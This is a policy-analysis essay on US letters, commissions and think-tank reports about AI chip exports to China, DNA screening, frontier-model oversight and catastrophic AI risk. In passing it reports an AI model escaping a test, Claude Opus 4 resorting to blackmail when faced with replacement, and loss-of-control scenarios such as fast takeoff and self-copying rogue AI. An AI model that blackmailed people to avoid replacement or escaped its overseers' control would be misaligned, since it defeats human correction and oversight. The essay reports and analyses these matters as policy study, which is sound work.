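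The formal rule came out the day before he spoke. BusinessWorld's *Trump’s greenlight for Nvidia AI chips to China draws fire from lawmakers* lists its conditions. An outside laboratory must test the chips before export, and China may receive at most half as many chips as American customers buy. Nvidia must certify that the United States has enough H200s, and Chinese customers must show adequate security and keep the chips out of military use. Jon Finer, formerly Biden's deputy national security adviser, objected that Commerce would have to rely on Chinese buyers to tell the truth about their customers.

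The signatories scored below zero on the preference attainment measure. For example, on a scale from 0 (free trade in AI chips) to 10 (a total ban), if the signatories wanted 8 and the government moved from 5 when it allowed the H20 to 3 when it allowed the H200, the score is |8 − 5| − |8 − 3| = −2. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice gives a negative score.

Two of the conditions resemble the signatories' complaints about American supply and Chinese military use, but this is weak evidence that the letter had any influence. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had spent 2025 promoting the Gain AI Act, a bill to give American companies first claim on AI chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia and the White House had it removed from that year's defence bill. If anyone pushed the administration into a promise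 about domestic supply, it is at least as likely to have been Banks as the signatories of a letter from the previous summer.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said that it had halted H200 shipments to China. So although the signatories failed to persuade Washington, few of the more powerful chips seem to have arrived. The approved buyers included Tencent and Alibaba, which the signatories had named as H20 customers. The Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies, which lends some weight to the signatories' doubts about civilian buyers but does not prove that either company passed chips to the army.

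In late 2026 the US government turned against the sales. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using restricted chips remotely through data centres in other countries. The Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). By early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip export bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

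The best explanation for the timing is a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer that American officials were investigating over suspected chip smuggling. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push* quotes an analyst, Owen Tedford, who saw "absolutely increased momentum" for the bills because of it. By then the letter was sixteen months old, and the bills would not restore what its signatories had wanted. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the first draft of one of them, the AI Overwatch Act, covered every chip as capable as the H20. According to Eastland, the aim a year later was to block chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell line, a generation beyond the H200.

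Former officials also argue against chip controls. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions to keep their technology from China. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip controls to have the same effect. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The satellite precedent is a serious one, but the Huawei figures support his case less because the company's sales grew during months when Washington was loosening its controls.

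### Competition and catastrophe

The H20 letter's signatories feared that China would build powerful AI that worked as intended. The letter never mentions extinction, loss of control or even an accident.

An argument from competition treats advanced AI as a source of national power and focuses on which country has more of it, while an argument from catastrophe treats AI as a danger to everyone, including the people who build it. Both can support the same policy, such as keeping chips from China. Someone who fears extinction may want this because fewer developers would then be near the frontier, or because a comfortable lead would allow American companies to slow down without being overtaken. But the H20 signatories wanted the spare chips to go to American developers, who would use them to go faster. Anyone worried about loss of control would consider the chips not much safer in the United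 States than in China.

On domestic rules, the arguments about competition and safety conflict. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that a reporter asked Trump in September 2026 whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. Trump said he had none, and that he worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI". The H20 letter shared that premise. Advocates who stress the race with China when they write about chips make it easier for officials to cite the race as a reason to reject safety rules.

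A letter's argument is also poor evidence of what its signatories privately believe. Organisers choose arguments to suit the recipient, and a claim about the Chinese army is more useful to a Commerce Secretary in the middle of trade talks than one about the end of humanity. A year after the H20 letter, Carson and Hammond both signed another ARI letter, about an AI model that had escaped from a test. The H20 letter therefore does not show whether the eleven former officials who signed it fear an AI catastrophe.

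### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, which both had staff sign the H20 letter, organised their own letter in June 2026. They asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders and keep records of exactly what they sold, so that investigators could trace an attack. Screening means checking who the customer is and comparing the sequence they ordered with those of dangerous pathogens. Many suppliers already do this, but no law requires it.

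This argument is about catastrophic misuse and doesn't depend on a belief in superintelligence. The signatories warned of "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept attackers from obtaining biological weapons. If expertise becomes easy to get, the materials are a sensible place to intervene.

*AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, signed the letter alongside dozens of experts in the life sciences and national security. The article identifies no former officials among them. Two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, also signed. Companies that screen voluntarily bear a cost that careless competitors don't, so a legal duty to screen would benefit them commercially. Their self-interest makes their support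 less convincing as a warning but more useful to a senator who expects industry to object.

Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation described the request as "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar had already introduced a bill to fulfill it in February, so the letter could at most have sped up the bill's progress. In June the bill was still moving slowly.

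The measure has limits even if it passes. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, as a reason to take biological attacks seriously. But he attributes them to a microbiologist who had worked at the Army's biodefence laboratory, and a check on DNA orders would hardly have stopped such a person.

### Trump's allies ask for government approval

In May 2026, Humans First, which calls itself a conservative social movement, made a much more demanding request to Trump. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that the letter's signatories wanted an executive order requiring the government to test and approve frontier models before their developers could release them. This would be a stricter licensing system than most Democrats had proposed.

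More than 60 people signed the letter, including Steve Bannon, the group's chairwoman Amy Kremer and about three dozen church leaders. Bannon was the only well-known former official. Signers came from groups that campaign on AI risk, not only from Trump's base. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among them.

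The signatories mixed populism with arguments about catastrophe. They complained of "unelected elites" who experiment on the public, and warned that frontier models could now, or soon would, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. In passages quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026), they asked the government to treat such models as seriously as nuclear materials and aircraft. The comparison explains the idea well, but there is no agreed test for a safe frontier model, whereas aviation regulators know fairly precisely what a safe aircraft must do.

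Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security on 2 June, 18 days after Humans First sent its letter. The order set the government a 60-day deadline that ran out on 1 August, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*. The timing does not show that the letter prompted the order, because the administration was already moving in this direction. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give the government early access to their models for security reviews. The order also apparently did not include mandatory approval, since ARI was still asking Trump at the end of July for clear rules on evaluation before release.

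Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, doubted that the letter would change anything "by itself". He thought the coalition behind it mattered more because it had money and could work at the state level, fund candidates and speak to church groups.

### After the Hugging Face breach

Carson and Hammond signed a second ARI letter, sent to Trump on 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI revealed the breach. In it, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked the administration to investigate, with the help of independent auditors, how the breach happened, whether existing safeguards and reporting were adequate, and how to prevent another.

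Their argument was about loss of control, but they used mild language and did not mention extinction. They called the breach a "warning shot" and cited a controlled test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when faced with replacement. They wrote that frontier models can behave in ways that developers neither intend nor manage to prevent.

The request was modest, because the president can order an inquiry without Congress and doing so doesn't commit him to any particular rule. The signatories said they hoped it would lead to requirements for transparency, testing before release and oversight of dangerous models. They copied the letter to the acting attorney general, the secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security, and two White House officials, any of whom could have taken up part of the request. No federal investigation has been traced to the letter. Most of the fifteen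 signatories ran or worked for advocacy and research groups, and Carson was the only prominent former official.

Seven weeks later, on 16 September, a larger coalition wrote to Schumer, majority leader John Thune and the rest of the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations declared that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Because the letter called existential risk only plausible, Consumer Reports and Common Cause could sign it alongside Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose colleagues consider extinction likely.

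The coalition had three demands for any Senate bill. The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards. Independent auditors should evaluate advanced models, and developers should not be able to refuse. Federal rules should be a floor, so that states could add stricter ones. The signatories called these the minimum they would expect and said that whistleblower protections and child safety rules for chatbots also deserved attention.

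The letter did not put the subject on the Senate's agenda. The Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) had reported two days earlier that Thune was already working with Democrats on a bill against the most catastrophic risks. In the same week, Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". Ten House members from both parties also wrote to their own leaders on 16 September to ask for urgent legislation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*.

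On 29 September, the White House responded to the general pressure with an accord that six AI companies signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments. This was close to the opposite of what the coalition wanted, since its members had just told the Senate that voluntary measures go only as far as the companies allow.

The coalition may do better in the new Congress. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than its own rules. She also planned audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Both changes match the coalition's demands, but the election is a simpler explanation than the coalition's advocacy. Democrats won control of both chambers that same month, which gave Trahan less need to satisfy Republicans who wanted broader preemption.

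### Borrowed names and a boundary case

In late 2025, when House majority leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the defence bill, ARI publicised a letter against it from state lawmakers rather than former officials. MacKenzie's *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* claims over 290 signers from 43 states, but its party breakdown of 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent adds up to 280.

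Few of the letter's signatories know more about AI than the members of Congress they were addressing. They had authority because the proposal would have taken away their own power to legislate, and because members of Congress depend on state politicians in their party. The final defence bill left preemption out. The letter probably reinforced existing opposition, since the Senate had rejected a similar measure by 99 votes to 1 earlier that year.

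Former CIA director Michael Hayden, the most senior intelligence official to sign any of these letters, signed one that had little to do with catastrophic risk. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to loosen its limits on the use of its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which a foreign adversary might do harm. More than two dozen people then wrote to the House and Senate Armed Services Committees. Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics* lists Hayden among them, along with retired vice admiral Donald Arthur and Diana Banks Thompson, who had also signed the H20 letter.

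When the letter appeared, Hegseth had announced Anthropic's designation on social media but had not yet given the company formal notice. The signatories called the designation an "inappropriate use of executive authority" and asked Congress for clear policies on AI in surveillance and lethal weapons. Machines that kill without human approval are close to what many AI safety groups fear, but the signatories based their case on the laws of armed conflict, the Fourth Amendment and the danger of blacklisting an American company for disagreeing with the government. None of these arguments depends on AI being a threat to civilisation, so counting the letter as a warning about catastrophe would make former officials look more worried than the text shows.

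Former officials signed in the greatest numbers when a letter concerned the Chinese military or the Pentagon's powers, both of which they had dealt with in office. The September letter, the only one to mention existential risk, lists no former officials. This may partly reflect ARI's choices, since a list of organisations with members and donors probably impressed senators more in the weeks before an election than another list of former officials would have. Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton signed no letter, but the Los Angeles Times reports that in September they urged Democrats to treat AI as an acute national security crisis.

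By November, serving senators were also making detailed requests. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), they asked Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to bring AI developers, cybersecurity companies and federal agencies together to defend the country's software. They cited newly discovered flaws in PHP, which millions of websites use, and reports of unauthorised AI agents in bank customers' accounts.

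### Requests and results

The table gives the position in early December 2026, except where a row states an earlier date.

| Letter | Organiser | Former officials | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2025, to the Commerce Secretary | ARI | At least 11 of 20 signatories, from administrations of both parties | Keep blocking H20 sales to China | Refused; the government later approved the more powerful H200 |
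| Late 2025, to Congress | ARI | None; state lawmakers signed | Keep preemption out of the defence bill | Granted, after an earlier 99–1 Senate vote against a similar measure |
| Early 2026, to the Armed Services Committees | Not reported | Hayden, Arthur, Banks Thompson and others | Set policies on AI in surveillance and lethal weapons | Dispute unresolved when the letter appeared |
| May 2026, to Trump | Humans First | Bannon | Order mandatory testing and approval of frontier models | Executive order on 2 June, apparently without mandatory approval |
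| June 2026, to Congress | Institute for Progress, Foundation for American Innovation | None named in press coverage | Require screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders | Bill still pending in June |
| 30 July 2026, to Trump | ARI | Carson | Investigate the Hugging Face breach with independent auditors | No investigation traced to the letter |
| 16 September 2026, to the Senate | Coalition including ARI | None listed | Binding standards, independent audits and a federal floor | Voluntary White House accord; a House redraft reportedly moves closer to the request |

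## Reports by commissions and think tanks

Report writers often have to define the problem, gather evidence, compare possible responses and defend the best one, sometimes over hundreds of pages, whereas people writing to an official can assume that the official knows roughly what the problem is. Congress may set up a commission to write a report, or an agency may pay a contractor for one, and in both cases the client chooses the question. This helps explain how, in 2024, one team with an official client called for a ban on training the most powerful AI systems while another called for a race to build them.

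### Falling behind as the danger

In 2018 Congress asked the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence how to advance AI for the country's security and defence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The other thirteen members included the heads of Oracle and Amazon's cloud business, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. The commission started work in March 2019 and by November had received more than 200 briefings, some classified.

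In their final report of March 2021, the commissioners concluded that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete with China in an age of AI. They proposed about $40 billion in federal spending. Funding for non-defence AI research would double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. A new academy would train technologists for government service, and everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university would get a green card.

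The commissioners wrote little about catastrophic risk. Their report has two halves, "Defending America in the AI Era" and "Winning the Technology Competition", and neither is about AI that escapes human control. They worried about unreliable military systems and wanted the government to declare that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, but their answer to most dangers was more and better American AI. At least four of them worked for companies that could expect to sell it, although the mandate from Congress is enough to explain the emphasis without assuming self-interest.

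The commission's public records offer unusually good material for checking how it reached its views. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued the commission, and in June 2020 a federal court ordered it to open its meetings and provide its records to the public. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue its work. Because the project is a think tank, it has no duty to open its meetings or records.

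The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, went much further on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The commissioners defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, which comes close to superintelligence. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that would surpass anything China had created. The commissioners stressed partnership between government and companies but offered no specific investment strategy, according to *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*.

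Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the idea by arguing that the first countries to exploit periods of rapid technological change had often shifted the global balance of power. Critics complained that the commission had very little evidence for such a drastic step.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project also leaves out the risk of losing control. An atomic bomb does nothing until somebody uses it, but an AGI that escaped its operators' control would endanger the winner of the race as much as the loser. A commission on China has much more reason to ask which country is ahead than to examine that risk.

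### A plan for the State Department

Eight months earlier, Gladstone AI, a small company, had published the opposite advice about nearly the same technology. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) defined AGI as AI that can outperform people in all economically and strategically relevant domains, and argued that it created risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction, including human extinction.

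Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* tells how the report came about. Brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had run an AI start-up, began briefing officials in 2021. Many agreed that the risks were significant but said another department was responsible for them. The brothers eventually found the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological threats. In October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, which had four employees, won the $250,000 contract. The third author, Mark Beall, was a former Defense Department official and Gladstone's chief executive at the time.

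Over thirteen months, the three authors spoke to more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud companies, AI safety organisations and the leading AI developers. They delivered a 247-page report to the State Department on 26 February 2024. Its first page carries a disclaimer that the views are not those of the US government. News coverage accurately described the report as government-commissioned, but readers could easily take that to mean the government agreed with it. The State Department did not answer Time's questions about the report or the bureau's decisions.

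Harris and colleagues focused on two dangers, the use of AI as a weapon and loss of control. They thought competition made both worse because the first company to reach AGI could expect most of the profits, which gave companies little reason to spend time on safety.

The plan runs in stages. In the first one to three years, the executive branch would use its existing powers to set up an observatory to follow advanced AI, impose interim safeguards on developers, and control the supply of advanced chips. Agencies would also train staff, plan for emergencies and pay for safety research. From about the fourth year, a new regulator created by Congress, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would license the development of powerful models, and developers would face civil and criminal liability. In the last stage, an international agency established by treaty would check compliance. The plan calls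 this defence in depth, meaning that the controls overlap so that one can fail without causing disaster.

Much of the design follows nuclear nonproliferation. In nuclear policy, "breakout time" is the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. For AI, Harris and colleagues define it as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. As an example, they describe rules under which training a model as good as GPT-4 would take 18 months, even on worst-case assumptions.

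A rough calculation shows how strict such rules would be. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, cites an estimate that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 computing operations to train. Eighteen months is about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, so regulators would have to hold an unlicensed actor to about

(2.1 × 10^25) ÷ (4.7 × 10^7) ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 operations per second.

About 450 of Nvidia's H100 chips could complete such a training run in 18 months at their rated speed. Real training runs fall well short of that speed, so the limit might be a thousand chips, at a time when Meta alone was planning to own 350,000. If better algorithms halve the computation needed, the same thousand chips will finish in nine months, and regulators will have to halve the limit to restore the 18-month margin. Harris and colleagues recognized this problem and suggested that the regulator might look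 into blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that this could hurt the American industry and prove unworkable.

### Objections to Gladstone's method and numbers

Mowshowitz shares most of Gladstone's fears but criticised its evidence. He thought the report might persuade someone new to the subject but would not convince an informed sceptic. Harris and colleagues had interviewed some 200 people but relied on comments from three to show that the developers lacked ways to keep control of their systems. A sceptic could assume that these were the three most worried people in the sample. Mowshowitz wanted to know what percentage of the interviewees considered their own company unprepared, a figure the report did not include.

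Gladstone had also asked some of its contacts how likely AI was to have "global and irreversible" effects during 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Mowshowitz found the question strange, since an AI campaign that swung a presidential election might count. The year passed without an AI catastrophe, but an uneventful year was likely even under those forecasts.

The report's proposed computing thresholds caused the most argument. Time reported that the report recommended that Congress make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The full report illustrated this with a system of tiers. Mowshowitz approved of the structure but objected to the specific thresholds, which would have banned models as large as the existing GPT-4.

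| Tier | Consequence for the developer | Gladstone's example (operations) | Mowshowitz's preference (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Must test whether the model is capable enough for tier 3 | 10^23 | 10^24 |
| 3 | Needs approval and must keep the model's weights secret | 10^24 | 10^25 to 10^26 |
| 4 | May not train the model | 10^25 | 10^27 to 10^28 |

Someone who had worked on the report replied to Mowshowitz's post that the numbers were only examples of how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any fixed number would soon have been out of date. The commenter also pointed to several disclaimers in the report. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the examples as proposals anyway. He was probably right, because a number in a table is far easier to report and attack than a method for choosing one.

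Other readers of the post doubted that any limit on computation could last. They argued that a legal limit gives researchers a strong incentive to do more with less computation, which makes the number of operations a worse guide to how dangerous a model is.

Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs without an outside shock. The government's practice was to use thresholds to decide who must report to it. Later legislation mostly supports his prediction. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have safety duties above 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which Gladstone's example would have prohibited training. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 was arguably the kind of shock Allen had in mind, and two months later Sanders and Casar proposed pausing advanced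 AI development.

Allen also questioned the proposal to outlaw the release of powerful models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. He said that American law has limited reach and that open-source developers might move to Europe. Edouard Harris said that he and his co-authors had spent a lot of time trying to avoid this recommendation. They kept it because users can cheaply strip the safeguards from a model whose weights they have, and nobody can take back weights once they are released.

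According to Mowshowitz, Gladstone failed to address the best argument against regulation, which is that governments do it badly and end up with something quite different from what the experts designed. He said it also left out the related danger of regulatory capture. He thought a plan of this type could survive both objections, but readers have to take that on trust.

Gladstone earned money by teaching officials about AI, so it stood to benefit from the report's recommendation that the government invest heavily in such teaching. By the time the report was published, Beall had left the company to start a super PAC, Americans for AI Safety, which launched the same day. The PAC aimed to get AI safety legislation through Congress by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none. A contractor who goes straight from a government report to electoral politics is easy for opponents to dismiss as a campaigner,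 but neither that move nor Gladstone's financial interest makes the analysis wrong.

### AI among six hazards

Unlike nonproliferation officials, emergency managers must divide their attention among many possible disasters. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, which the research organisation RAND runs for the department, to help with the assessment that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires.

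RAND (2024) covered AI together with asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. AI had its own chapter, although the Act does not name it. The report's coverage gave AI a place in ordinary government planning.

RAND's researchers found that global catastrophic risk as a whole had risen in recent years and would probably rise further in the coming decade. Their chapter on AI considers five ways AI could lead to disaster. Three involve making another hazard worse (nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage). The other two are the disruption of social, economic and political systems and "global human disempowerment", in which people lose the ability to direct their own future.

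The common framework lets officials compare AI with dangers that the government already plans for, but it hides a large difference in the quality of the evidence. Geologists can use traces of past eruptions to estimate how often supervolcanoes erupt, while nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. RAND's researchers sensibly dealt with this by discussing the uncertainty and timing of the AI risk separately, but an official dividing a budget will still want a numerical estimate.

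RAND later moved from studying the size of the risk to comparing remedies. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) considered the effectiveness of existing safeguards uncertain, so they asked 24 American experts which measures would do most to prevent cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. They used a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. This method can show where informed people agree, but their agreement doesn't establish that a measure works. The opinions of a group of 24 also depend heavily on who chose its members.

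### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. No agency had requested it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplied data to AI developers. The paper bases its argument on the theory of nuclear deterrence and includes no original survey or experiment.

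*Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage over its rivals, or destroy everyone if its developers lost control of it. A rival that saw either outcome coming would try to prevent it. It could start with spying, move on to cyberattacks that quietly ruin a training run, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. Because the United States and China can both do this, the paper argues, neither can safely race to build superintelligence. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and building up American industry, particularly chip manufacturing.

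On this view, the Manhattan Project proposed by the China commission would be a serious mistake, because it would be impossible to hide and China would have every reason to sabotage it. Schmidt, who had signed a report about winning the competition four years earlier, was now warning against trying to win it outright, though the paper still calls for American strength in chips and drones.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and each side knows what would provoke retaliation. But a government can't easily tell an ordinary training run from a bid for dominance, and it may not see an important advance in algorithms at all. An attack on a data centre might also start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends some precautions, such as clear rules about escalation and data centres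 far from cities. These would make sabotage less dangerous, but they would do little to help a government know when to carry it out.

### A report for people who disagree

In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published *Converging Risks*, the most recent large report on AI and catastrophe. Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project founded FAS, now a think tank, in 1945. The report grew out of an 18-month partnership with the Future of Life Institute, which also paid for it. Yong-Bee Lim, the associate director of FAS's global risk programme, led the work. The partners held six roundtables and six briefings for policymakers, and more than 300 people took part.

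Lim and his colleagues begin with a disagreement about AI that they don't expect to resolve. Some people regard AI as a mirage and worry mostly about hype, fraud and wasted money. Others see a "normal technology", powerful in the way electricity was, which institutions can learn to manage. A third group expects AI to become an autonomous power that may escape human control. Each view suggests different priorities, so Lim and his colleagues advise officials to ask which view a proposal assumes, what evidence would count against that view, and whether the evidence will arrive in time to matter. Their own analysis relies mainly on the second and third views, because those views imply the largest risks.

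They organise that analysis with a formula from the world of homeland security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers who might do harm and with what means, vulnerability covers weaknesses in defences, and consequence is the resulting damage. Because the three terms are multiplied, total risk would almost double (1.25³ ≈ 1.95) if AI made each of them 25% worse. Under the formula, a defender can also lower risk by reducing any one of the three, for example by hardening hospital networks when nobody can stop the attackers.

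The formula works best when its three terms are independent, but according to the paper, they often are not in the case of AI. Loss of control is the clearest example. Weak oversight of a powerful system is a vulnerability, but if the system exploits it, the system itself becomes the threat. The formula is therefore most useful for assessing misuse and least useful for assessing loss of control, the danger that most worries the Future of Life Institute.

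The Federation of American Scientists describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In a fast takeoff, AI systems automate AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and the results soon outpace human supervision. In gradual disempowerment, people hand over decisions bit by bit to systems they understand less and less, without any single moment of crisis. The federation says current systems do not appear to have all the abilities that loss of control would require. It compares a rogue AI to the NotPetya malware of 2017, which did more than $10 billion of damage, and Covid-19, which cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. Both copied themselves beyond anyone's control, but neither was an intelligent adversary, so the federation says the harm from a rogue AI could be far greater.

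They treat these worst cases as stress tests and do not estimate their likelihood. One of the participants, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, published a paper the same month on how to express uncertainty about AI risk without a probability of doom. Omitting probabilities avoids false precision, but it means officials cannot tell whether a scenario warrants a tabletop exercise or a new federal agency.

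The authors recommend that the government first build up its own expertise, above all at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, so that it need not rely on companies' assurances. They then call for better testing and early warning, security for model weights, strict rules for military and other dangerous uses, early access to new capabilities for defenders, and preparation in case prevention fails. They warn that measurement can turn into "dashboard theater" if nobody acts on the results. They treat California's and New York's frontier AI laws as useful evidence, but not as finished models for a federal law.

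The report differs from the Future of Life Institute's campaign in an important respect, since its main recommendations do not include a ban on superintelligence. Readers might still suspect that the institute paid for a report that agrees with it. Its executive director was closely involved in the project, and the acknowledgements include Jon Wolfsthal, who led the federation's global risk work for a time and signed the institute's 2025 statement. But the range of contributors is fairly wide. It includes Mark Beall of the Gladstone report, now president of the AI Policy Network, the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, researchers from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment, and the director of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own safety association.

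The Federation of American Scientists also tried to reach politicians. Its briefing book, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), condenses the argument and covers AI's benefits to the economy and the military before the dangers. The federation launched the main report with a gala at the International Spy Museum in Washington. According to its press release (2026), Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal received awards there, and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, was due to speak on a panel. Blumenthal had introduced his bill on AI risk the year before, so the award can't have prompted it. Such events maintain good relations with members of Congress who already agree, and may make it easier to get meetings later.

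### Early reports and late ones

Reports may matter most while an issue is new, because politicians have not yet settled on a view and will adopt one from experts. The national security commission fits this idea best. Its members published their first recommendations in March 2020, long before most voters had heard of chatbots, and Congress included most of them in the defence act for 2021. Their view of AI as a contest with China remains common in Washington. But Congress had already treated AI as a national security issue when it created the commission, so the commissioners may have developed that view more than they introduced it.

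Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, published *Technology Roulette* in 2018 at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank. He warned that armed forces seeking technological superiority could lose control of what they built. Danzig had the right background and audience, and he wrote five years before senators held a hearing at which extinction was a main theme. But his early warning had limited influence because no official body was waiting for it, no recent incident supported it, and readers could not connect it to a well-known product.

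The State Department ordered the Gladstone report when hardly anyone in government felt responsible for the subject, which should have been an ideal moment. By the time the report appeared, ChatGPT had made AI a public controversy, companies and campaigners had taken positions, and the report's proposals were far outside what officials would consider. The China commission published even later, but its proposal for a race fitted a view that many members of Congress already held.

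By 2026 AI companies had begun to write the policy options themselves, which left think tanks to point out what was missing from them rather than define the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which had earlier proposed an early-warning system for loss of control, published a detailed critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation of frontier AI. It found that OpenAI had worked out the preemption of state laws far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and independent assessors on which the rest of the plan would depend. Anthropic published its own plan eight days after OpenAI's, proposing government testing modelled on aviation safety.

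## Hearings and letters from members of Congress

Hearing transcripts and members' letters are the best public evidence of whether Congress took up the advocates' claims. Transcripts record what a member said, when, and in answer to whom, and members who write to the Speaker or a cabinet secretary usually give their reasons. But private briefings leave no transcript, and a member can repeat an argument without naming who supplied it.

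### Counting mentions

There appears to be no published count of the hearings, speeches or letters in which members mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. An older series covers AI as a whole and does not separate catastrophic risk from other AI topics. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists 173 pieces of legislation on AI, 70 committee reports and 243 Congressional Research Service reports for the Congress of 2019 to 2021, more than triple the total for the previous Congress. The searches covered only the full phrases "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and repeated mentions within one event counted once.

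*What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, surveys what members of Congress have said about AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for every member's statements, and GPT-4o scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much they focused on China. The search found no substantial quotes from 151 members. The post says roughly 20 members took AGI seriously and lists 21 names. By its own labels, 14 of those listed show at least some concern about safety. The other seven, six of them Republicans, mostly fear losing a race to China.

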